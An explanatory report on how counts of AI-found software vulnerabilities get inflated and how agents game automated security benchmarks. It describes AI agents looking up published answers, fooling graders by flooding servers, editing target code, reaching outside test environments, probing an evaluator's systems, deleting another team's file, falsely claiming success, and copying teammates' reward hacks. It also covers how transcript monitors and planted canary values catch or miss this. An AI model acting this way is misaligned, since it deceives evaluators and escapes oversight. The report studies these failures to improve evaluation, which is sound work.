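Counting the same bug more than once can also change which tool looks better. AFLFast, an improved version of AFL, produced far more unique crashes than AFL in these trials, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). The inflation came from the researchers' choice of measure, not from gaming, since a fuzzer changes inputs at random and doesn't respond to how researchers will later count the results.

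The exact ratios come from one program, but large ratios are not unusual. *GPTrace* (Herter, 2025) tested a method for removing duplicates on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 targets. Those inputs came from 50 distinct bugs, an average of about 6,000 per bug.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shortcut to score AI models. It gives a model a program and asks for inputs that crash the program in as many distinct places as possible. Each crash is identified by its type and up to three function names from the call stack. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can count several times if different paths lead to it, but they consider it impractical to work out the true cause of every crash by hand.

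Unlike a fuzzer, an agent can learn from the scoring. In this benchmark, a tool tells the model after each successful crash whether it was "new" or a "duplicate". A model that had found one defect could look for other routes to it and get another "new" each time. The scores alone can't show whether any model did this. In one challenge, built on the PDF library PDFBox, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced eight distinct crashes and Claude Opus 4.8 only four, although Opus scored 196 points on the whole benchmark and Haiku 58. Sheng and colleagues limit the effect by counting at most three crashes per challenge, which made the two models equal on that one. This keeps a single program with many crashes from dominating the total, but one defect reached by three routes can still score as much as three defects.

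Counts can also rise because different people report the same bug. Bagnall (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing system, are reported more than once. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, an open-source developer, who said that the Linux kernel's security list had begun to receive duplicates every day, which had never happened before. People run similar tools on the same code, so each person may count correctly and the error appears only when someone adds their totals together. Duplicates can also come to light late. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger listed two in September 2026 and 1,670 in November.

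### Old flaws and high ratings

A finding can be real, distinct and properly demonstrated but already fixed. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the Linux kernel's creator, complained that people on the security list spent their time telling bug reporters that "that was already fixed a week/month ago", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Most such cases are probably honest mistakes by people who tested an old copy of the code. They are easy to detect because the fix has an earlier date than the report.

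CVE-2026-41254 is a flaw in Little CMS that lets a malicious colour profile make the library read a few bytes beyond the end of its data. The library's maintainer had already fixed it, and alleges that the person who obtained the CVE record copied the finding from the published fix to collect credit. If so, a human's choice explains the case. But this is one side of a dispute, and a CVE record for a fixed flaw can be useful. A fix in the development code doesn't protect people who still run the last release, and they can learn from the record that they need to update. The record inflates a count only when someone presents the old flaw as a new discovery.

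Severity ratings for the same flaw also varied widely. The maintainer thinks it is impossible to exploit and at worst makes some programs stop with an error. Its first official score was 4.0 out of 10, which the National Vulnerability Database later raised to 7.5. The rating depends largely on whether a crash counts as serious harm, and a finder who wants a high score can usually argue that it does.

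Overstating severity raises the number of high-severity findings, the figure that announcements tend to quote, without changing the total. An overstated rating is poor evidence of gaming by itself, because ratings are unreliable even when the rater has nothing to gain. ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn't up to scratch anymore* reports that the security company Sonatype judged the official database to have overstated severity in 62% of the cases it scored and understated it in 34%. Sonatype sells its own vulnerability data, so its ratings are not a neutral standard. Still, the errors went in both directions, as honest raters' errors do, so a finder whose ratings are almost never lower than the maintainer's deserves a closer look.

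### Real flaws that were easy to find

Every check so far examines one finding at a time, so an agent that picks easy targets will pass all of them. Cloudflare noticed that a single run of its early system found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. A limited search probably behaves this way even without a reward for easy bugs. Counting bugs would strengthen the tendency, for the reasons in the ten-hour example, but Cloudflare does not report testing this.

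Operators can also bias the results. Cloudflare's system flags any search that ends with no findings as "shallow" and runs it again, since an empty result often means that a tool crashed. The reasoning is sound, but rerunning only the empty searches can add false findings. Suppose a piece of code contains no flaw, and each search of it has a 10% chance of producing a false finding that survives the checks. Rerunning the search once whenever it comes back empty raises the overall chance of a false finding to 19%. It would be fairer to also rerun a random sample of the searches that reported findings, and see how many of those findings reappear.

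An agent can also raise its count by reporting flaws in abandoned versions of software, where real flaws are plentiful but fixing them helps almost nobody. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, accepts a bug as a vulnerability only if the reporter shows that it affects a version people still maintain, which rules out such reports. It also excludes bugs that depend on settings whose documentation already warns that they lower security.

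Benchmark designers can assign the targets and give more points for hard ones. Sheng and colleagues multiply a model's score on each of their 77 challenges by a difficulty factor from one to five. The factor is one for the 33 challenges on which all three of their test models caused a crash, and five for the 13 on which none did. They admit this is circular, because the factors used to score the three models come from those models' own results. In ordinary use there may be no such list, and the signs that an agent picked easy targets are findings clustered in a few files or one class of bug, with no record of a serious search in large parts of the program.

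### Patches and closed alerts

Other counts that security teams use have the same weakness. If managers judge a team by how many alerts it closes, the team could close them without reading them. This would show up in closed alerts that come back or later turn out to have been real attacks.

Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports that 65–75% of the working patches written by leading AI agents brought back vulnerabilities that developers had already found and fixed. Its main example is a 2023 flaw in Starlette, a Python framework for building websites. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in the result. If the figure is even roughly right, a count of patches that pass their tests can rise while old vulnerabilities return. The figure alone doesn't show whether the agents were gaming the count or making mistakes, but mistakes seem likelier, since an agent that rewrites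 code may not know why an odd-looking check was there.

A patch can also be correct but hardly matter. Leemhuis quotes Torvalds on an unusually large test release of Linux 7.1, full of "fixes" that Torvalds called trivial and, in many cases, irrelevant so late in the cycle. Not all of them were security patches, and we can't tell from their number whether the contributors wanted credit, had faster tools or were being thorough.

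| Form of inflation | Trace in the data | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented flaw | The report cites functions, lines or fixes that the named version lacks | Look up every citation in the source and run the proof |
| Flaw the agent planted | The tested code differs from the original | Run the proof on a clean copy |
| Tautological test | The test calls the dangerous function directly | Demand input by a route open to an attacker |
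| Attacker who already has the access | The attacker gains no new power | Compare the claim with the project's threat model |
| One flaw counted many times | A single fix stops several proofs | Apply each fix and rerun all the proofs |
| Same flaw from several finders | Matching reports arrive close together | Compare reports across finders before adding totals |
| Known flaw reported as new | The fix or a public discussion predates the report | Search the project's history and test the newest code |
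| Inflated severity | The finder's ratings differ from the maintainer's in one direction | Have someone rate the flaw without seeing the finder's rating |
| Easy targets | Findings bunch in a few files, simple bug classes or old versions | Review what the agent searched, and assign some targets |
| Patches that reopen old flaws | New tests pass, but an old exploit works again | Run the proofs for past vulnerabilities on the patched code |
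| Alerts closed unread | Closed alerts return or prove to be attacks | Reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts |

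## What have agents done when a security test scored them automatically, and how was it noticed?

Specification gaming is easier to prove in a test than in a real search for flaws, because whoever set the test knows the answer. Many security tests work like capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a secret string called a flag. A program awards the point if the agent submits the right string, no matter how the agent got it.

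The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman summarised the findings in late 2025. Some agents had obtained information that gave away the answer, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Others had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, which it calls grader gaming.

### CAISI's search through its own records

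CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave each one to three AI models. A transcript is the full record of a session, with the instructions, the agent's messages, its commands and their results. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer model also received the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what should and shouldn't count. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and listed the messages for a person to check. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

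Early versions of the tool raised many false alarms. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an agent had solved the task, and they mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the official write-ups. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag, for example, every internet search, then narrowing the rules after people have read the flagged cases. Starting broad makes sense because people can discard false alarms, but they will never see a transcript that no reviewer flagged.

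One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past capture-the-flag contests. Competitors often publish their solutions after a contest. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 passed a task by finding a solution online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did the same. These four cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench records.

Grader gaming was more common on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability. The scoring program checks the target server for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the vulnerability to trap the server in an endless loop. It instead overwhelmed the server with data, and the program counted this as a success. CAISI found gaming like this in 4.80% of the records from its internal version of the test, which had 15 tasks. Several models exploited loopholes in the same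 few tasks, so weak checks on those tasks probably explain more of the gaming than any one model's habits do. Both percentages are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench comparison guessed at a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, at least seven models edited their local copy of the target's source code to make it easier to attack. This didn't work because the scoring program checked a separate server that the agents couldn't edit. The same kind of edit had worked for Cloudflare's agents, whose exploits ran against the edited copy. CAISI only presumes that its agents were trying to change the real target, and some of the edits may have been ordinary experiments.

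CAISI's original instructions didn't forbid agents from looking up Cybench answers or require them to use the named vulnerability on CVE-Bench. The agents still gamed the specification, but these cases are poor evidence that the models would disobey a clear rule. CAISI has since added both rules. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms by giving reviewers a definite rule to apply.

### The two faulty checks in CVE-Bench

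In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain that the CVE-Bench team found two of the benchmark's checks too loose.

Some tasks require the agent to trick a web application into contacting a server that should be off limits. The scoring program checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly, without tricking the application. The test's developers noticed because an agent built on GPT-4o, which they considered fairly weak at reasoning, kept succeeding at a complex task. They changed the server to accept connections only from the application. This change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

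Other tasks involve SQL injection, an attack that inserts extra instructions into a database query. In the time-based form, the attacker adds an instruction to pause if a guess about the data is right, so a slow reply means the guess was right. The scoring program looked for the pause instruction in the database's log. But a database can log an instruction without carrying it out, because it skips any condition that can no longer affect the result. Agents therefore got credit for pauses that never happened. In version 2.0, agents have to extract data from a specified column. This affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

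Zhu and colleagues describe both fixes as preventing cheating, but gaming probably doesn't account for the whole fall. An agent that tried the injection in good faith and got it wrong would have left the same line in the log and passed the old check. The new check is also harder, because an agent whose pause worked but that couldn't extract the data would have passed before and would fail now. Contacting the forbidden server directly looks more like gaming, though an agent could also have misread the task.

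The team also fixed simpler mistakes that an agent could benefit from without trying to game the test. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and one had let anyone open the administrator's page without a password.

### How often agents cheat depends on the test

CAISI's 0.3% figure for Cybench is a poor guide to how agents behave when they can search the web freely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The agents had a web search tool, and in the baseline condition nobody told them not to look for answers. They passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The only model that never cheated passed no tasks.

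Those 78 passes are about 15% of all sessions, still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Kouremetis and colleagues also used a broader definition. They counted any search that named the contest or looked for a published solution, even if the agent never downloaded one.

They then repeated the test with each of two warnings. The first told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and the second listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of passes that involved cheating fell to 14.7% with the first warning and 5.9% with the second. The effect was much larger than BAITBENCH found for prompts that stressed valid work, perhaps because these warnings named the exact shortcuts. The warnings reduced web searches, but the number of sessions in which the agent snooped around the test environment rose slightly, from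 15 to 20. In seven sessions under the stricter warning, the agent referred to the rule and then broke it.

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. That is true of the baseline passes, but it understates what the models could do without cheating. At baseline, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly. With the first warning, it passed 11, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and the team estimates that chance can shift a result by about four tasks, but both increases in clean passes are larger than that. Both models had apparently looked up answers to tasks they could have solved themselves.

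In *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), adding web search to an existing agent also raised its success rate on a set of old contest tasks, from 12.59% to 24.07%. The execution logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied a flag, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers. Some of the rise may be legitimate, since human competitors also search the web for techniques.

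Lee and colleagues' remedy is to enter agents in live contests, which have no published solutions yet. Their agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. The live contests may simply have been harder, so cheating may not explain the whole gap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least sometimes. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

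The most recent comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers ordinary work, not security tasks. The AI security startup launched it in December 2026 to rank 20 models by how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

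Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but an agent that deletes another team's file won't necessarily invent vulnerabilities.

| Who measured | Tasks | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench | Sessions that succeeded by cheating | 0.3% |
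| CAISI | CVE-Bench, internal version | Sessions that succeeded by cheating | 4.80% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench, medium difficulty, no warning | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | The same tasks, strict warning | Passes that involved cheating | 5.9% |
| AISI | Its own hacking tests, GPT-5.4 | Sessions with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | 25 ordinary work scenarios | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% to 62.8% |

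These rates have different denominators, so they shouldn't be ranked against one another. A security agent's cheating rate depends on the model, its instructions and its environment, so an operator can't infer it from a ranking of models.

### Answers outside the test environment

Evaluators could stop most lookups by cutting off internet access, but agents often need some to install software. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in its security tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites.

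*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports Frontier Security's account of a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The test used AISI's open-source evaluation software and blocked most of the web, but the sites it allowed for software maintenance included GitHub, where the benchmark's solutions were public. The model checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark and read the answer. This is one company's account of one challenge, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a network setting let the model score without solving the challenge. Frontier Security advises evaluators to block all network access by default and to examine the agent's commands and network traffic as well as its score.

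Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models looked for a benchmark's answers outside their test environment, including on systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In a milder case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. A security alert exposed the attempt, which did no damage.

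Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that this problem is worse for security agents than for others. An agent that is good at breaking into systems may find the test environment easier to attack than the target, especially if the target is a well-tested library and the environment is an ordinary Linux machine. They conclude that the environment has to be more secure than the target. More capable agents would then need better-defended tests, so a test that was safe for last year's models may not be safe now.

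### When the model already knows the answer

Cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from recalling an answer that was in its training data. Endor Labs, a software security company, runs a league table of agents that repair vulnerable code. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the company re-scored the table after Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to take first place. In the coding tool Cursor, the model's pass rate on the security tests fell from 24.7% to 20.7%, which put it in fourth place. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

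Reviewers confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the table. In 137 of them, the model reproduced the published fix from memory. The evidence was often strong. Some repairs contained the original developers' comments word for word, occasionally with their typos, or cited a CVE identifier that appeared nowhere in the task. In six cases, the agent found a repaired copy of the code in its workspace. One of those agents wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out on its own, but the transcript contained no earlier draft, and the repair matched the copy character for character.

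Endor Labs treats recall from memory as cheating because its instructions ruled out every way of recovering an existing fix. That seems too strict, because a model can't set aside a fix it has memorized and may not be able to distinguish recall from reasoning. It would probably write the same repair if nobody were scoring it, so it probably isn't gaming the score. CAISI uses "solution contamination" only for answers that an agent obtains during the test, which excludes recall from memory. The re-scoring was still right to remove these repairs, since they don't show how the agent would handle a new flaw.

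The re-scoring also corrected errors that the agents had not caused. The old method allowed a set number of failed tests without checking which ones had failed. One repair passed with two failures when three were allowed, although one of the two was the only test for the vulnerability. Other repairs failed despite passing every security test. Correcting these undeserved failures raised some scores, including a gain of 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool. Endor Labs would have missed them if it had looked only for undeserved passes.

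### How reliable are the ways of catching it?

Model reviewers can read far more transcripts than people can, but when cheating is rare, most of their alarms can be false, as with rare flaws. Suppose 30 out of 10,000 transcripts contain a successful cheat, which is CAISI's rate for Cybench. A reviewer that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 27 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. People would have to read all of these roughly 127 transcripts to find the 27 cheats, and the reviewer would miss the other three.

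Few evaluators publish such error rates. AISI tested its reviewer on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but it gives no miss rate and describes the results as lower bounds. It advises others to validate a scanner by comparing a sample of its results with human labels. Kouremetis and colleagues didn't measure their reviewer's accuracy beforehand. They cite a benchmark in which the best model was right 74.42% of the time on a related task, judging safety risks in 569 records of agents' behaviour.

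When Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts themselves, they found that their reviewer missed cheating deep in transcripts with more than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and for phrases such as the names of contests. The reviewer then reconsidered each passage that only the program had flagged, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. If neither the reviewer nor the program found anything, the team automatically treated the transcript as clean, so a new kind of cheating deep in a long transcript could still go undetected.

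Asking agents whether they cheated doesn't work well. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have believed that the action was allowed. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in the reasoning they wrote while working. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes the written reasoning an even less complete record.

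Abdelnabi and colleagues propose hiding long random strings where an honest solver has no reason to look, such as in a false answer file next to the scoring program. If a string appears in an agent's output, the agent must have read the file, because it could not have guessed the string. This check doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcript, and false alarms should be rare if the evaluator chooses the hiding place well. Choosing it takes some care with security agents, whose honest work includes listing files and looking for secrets.

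A planted value catches only the agents that find and repeat it. It would have missed the server flooding on CVE-Bench and the fixes that models recalled from memory. An agent could read the value and leave it out of its answer, which is a reason to record file access from outside the environment, as Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest. They don't report any trials of planted values against cheating agents, so the method's detection rate is unknown.

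If the evaluator has kept the transcripts, re-scoring can correct a published result after a loophole is discovered, but it can't establish what the agent would have done without the loophole. Counting every cheated pass as a failure gives a minimum for the agent's ability. That minimum can be far below the agent's actual ability, as GPT-5.4's jump from two clean passes to nine shows. Running the agent again with the loophole closed gives a better estimate but costs more.

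### What carries over to real searches

Agents that cheated in these tests mostly did so by finding an answer somebody had already written down. An agent searching for unknown flaws has no such answer to find, so the 37.1% in Kouremetis and colleagues' baseline is not an estimate of how many findings from real searches are fake. The closest equivalent in a real search is reporting an already fixed flaw as a new discovery.

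Grader gaming carries over more directly from tests to deployment. A validator that accepts any crash as proof of a vulnerability will accept one caused by flooding the server, whether the agent is deployed or being tested. It can also accept honest mistakes. In an invented example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agent writes a program to test its target, the program crashes because of its own memory error, and the agent blames the target. This adds a false vulnerability to the count even though the agent wasn't trying to game it.

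Operators searching for unknown flaws also have no intended solution to check an agent's work against. Having one made CAISI's reviewers much more reliable. Tests therefore exaggerate both how many answers an agent can steal and how easily anyone would catch it doing so.

Real searches may put more pressure on agents than tests do in one respect, because most honest sessions find nothing. An agent that has to return a finding therefore often has a task it can't complete, as AISI's model did. The AISI case was a single incident, but Thaman's agents also took more shortcuts when the honest route became longer.

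There is little direct evidence from real use, and it comes from programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The equivalent in a security system would be an agent marking a finding as validated when no validator had accepted it. Validators should therefore record their verdicts where the searching agents can't write.

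Large security systems also run many agents side by side, and cheating can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose work had to pass an automated check. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

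Vaid's agents weren't looking for vulnerabilities, and the rates could be quite different for agents that are. But operators often let security agents read one another's findings to avoid duplicates, so until somebody repeats the experiment on such a system, it would be prudent to delete faked findings from the shared record. Marking them as rejected may not stop other agents from copying them.

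## How do reported counts compare with what maintainers confirm and fix?

Real software has no complete list of its vulnerabilities, so the best check on an agent's findings is whether maintainers confirm and fix them. The fullest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. As part of the project, Anthropic scans open-source software and publishes running totals on a dashboard.

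### The dashboard of 2 November 2026

By that date, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 of the flaws.

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
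|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 6,009 confirmed ÷ 6,376 reviewed | When an outside firm examines a finding, how often does it judge the bug to be real? |
| 71.5% | 3,635 acknowledged ÷ 5,087 reported | How often has a maintainer responded to a report? |
| 12.4% | 629 patched ÷ 5,087 reported | How often has a report led to a patch so far? |
| 1.7% | 629 patched ÷ 37,966 candidates | How much of everything the models suspected has a patch so far? |

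All four rates are correct. An admirer of the programme could quote 94.2% and a critic 1.7% without disagreeing about a single fact.

Many candidates outside the 1.7% could still be real, because the firms had not looked at 31,590 of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. The share of all candidates that are real is between about 16%, if all the unexamined ones are false, and 99%, if they are all real.

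The 1.7% also depends on how fast the models search. In early October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Searching less would have kept the percentage higher without making anyone safer.

The 71.5% is less encouraging than it looks because a report counts as acknowledged once a maintainer responds, even if the response rejects the finding. The headline figures don't include the number of reports that maintainers accepted as new vulnerabilities, which matters most here.

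### What the 94.2% covers

The firms reproduce each issue and decide whether the bug is real. Duplicates and bugs that a maintainer won't fix still count as true positives, because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainer sees the report.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for projects that accept unreviewed reports. Penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Because the dashboard's definition of a true positive includes duplicates, 99% of this batch would qualify, but only 88% were both real and new.

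The reviewed findings are not a random sample either, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look high or critical in severity. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported results for 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 vulnerabilities of that severity. The projection is reliable only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, and they may not if, for instance, reviewers began with the clearest proofs.

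The drop in severity could be a sign of exaggeration. In September, Garrity (2026) found a similar drop for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. But we should expect some drop whenever people review the highest ratings first, because those ratings are more likely to be too high by chance. To find out how much of the drop comes from bias, somebody would also have to re-rate a sample of the findings that Claude considered minor.

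The 94.2% also doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers received, because only 1,862 of the 5,087 had gone through an outside firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything, and says that total may include false positives. It still calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in the dashboard's opening text.

### Progress since May

When Anthropic opened the dashboard on 22 May, it listed 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches. By November, the number of candidates had grown by 65%, reports had more than tripled and patches had grown more than sixfold. The share of reports with a patch had doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%.

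Some of that improvement comes from a change in counting, because in November Anthropic stopped counting reports that it had found to be duplicates of one another. Adding back every finding that Anthropic has marked as duplicate or withdrawn would lower the November share to 8.8%, which is still higher than in May. Patching has sped up, but the number of candidates without a patch still rose from about 22,900 to 37,300.

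### VulnCheck's 217 fixes and Anthropic's 629

On 9 November, VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. It counted only 217 fixes after seven months, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Since September, by its count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also found it odd that the true-positive rate had risen from 90.8% at the ledger's launch to 94.2%, even though Anthropic had marked more findings as duplicate or withdrawn than as fixed.

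VulnCheck took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a coded fingerprint, and Anthropic adds the project's name only when the disclosure window closes. That normally happens after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes early enough. In September, Garrity could count the projects behind every entry marked "fixed", so Anthropic apparently uses that label only after the window closes. A flaw that a maintainer recently patched would therefore still be listed as "disclosed".

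The totals support this reading. The ledger's 217 fixed and 4,866 disclosed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. Both sources therefore seem to cover the same findings, and the 412 patches missing from VulnCheck's count are probably among the entries marked "disclosed".

Disclosure windows don't explain all 412, though. Garrity had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger only 202. On the usual timetable, the windows for those 421 should have closed by late October, so the ledger should have shown at least 421 fixes on 2 November, about 200 more than it did. Anthropic may have extended some windows or left some entries out of date, since it updates the ledger in occasional batches, but outsiders can't tell which.

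So 629 is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, and 217 is closer to the number an outsider can look up. The claim of 15 new fixes in two months is probably also too low, because the dashboard's total rose by 208 over that period. VulnCheck's own tracking also suggests a figure above 217, since it attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, although a CVE record doesn't guarantee a fix.

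Duplicates can't lower the rising true-positive rate, because Anthropic counts them as true positives. Many of them may never have entered the calculation. When Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, the totals it listed as having fallen included direct reports but not the total that went through the firms. Withdrawals are an unreliable sign of error, because Anthropic withdraws an entry both when it retracts a finding and when an edit to the details gives the finding a new entry.

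Changing denominators also cause confusion in press coverage. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated vulnerabilities. Many of them must be direct reports that no outside firm had checked. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment and had received none by 11 November.

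VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings about the danger. This is weak evidence, because the programme is meant to help maintainers fix flaws before attackers learn of them, and flaws fixed that way will never appear in a list of exploited flaws.

### What curl decided

VulnCheck's other main evidence came from curl, whose maintainers had asked to join OSS Scanner. On 5 November they received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. When VulnCheck wrote about it four days later, curl had published 34 of the reports. Of those 34, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine open.

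Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave verdicts on all 45 findings on 18 November. Of these, 36 were plain bugs, five were low-severity vulnerabilities, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities had fallen from six to five, so at least one early confirmation was reversed.

The verdicts from curl are roughly consistent with Anthropic's true-positive rate, though VulnCheck argues that they cast doubt on it. Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model. Of the 45 curl findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, so by that definition the batch did about as well as the findings the firms reviewed. By curl's definition, only 11% were vulnerabilities, so the model was usually mistaken about whether an attacker could benefit. A reader who sees "94.2% true positives" under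 a heading about vulnerabilities would not expect so few of the curl findings to qualify.

The batch is a demanding test in some ways, because Claude had itself rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and no human had reviewed them. Stenberg also says that curl has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the rejected findings might have been accepted a year earlier. Other maintainers have been happier. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

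The curl results also show a weakness in counting patches. Within two weeks, curl's maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 problems. At most five of those roughly 30 were vulnerabilities, so at least 25 were ordinary bugs. Anthropic is right that patches are a more reliable proxy than true positives, but a patch count can include many fixes that make no difference to an attacker.

### Why so few reports have led to patches

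In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Many maintainers were also already overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Delay was a good explanation for the gap between reports and patches in May, but it explains less now. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws in those reports, only 39% of the reports would have led to a patch after more than five months. The true share must be lower if any later report led to a patch, though it could be somewhat higher if the early reports included many duplicates. Anthropic also said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can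 only include bugs that maintainers had already patched.

Many of the early reports were probably not urgent. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without vetting, and Claude rated only 175 of those as high or critical. A volunteer with little time could reasonably leave the rest for later. Unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner aren't subject to the 90-day deadline.

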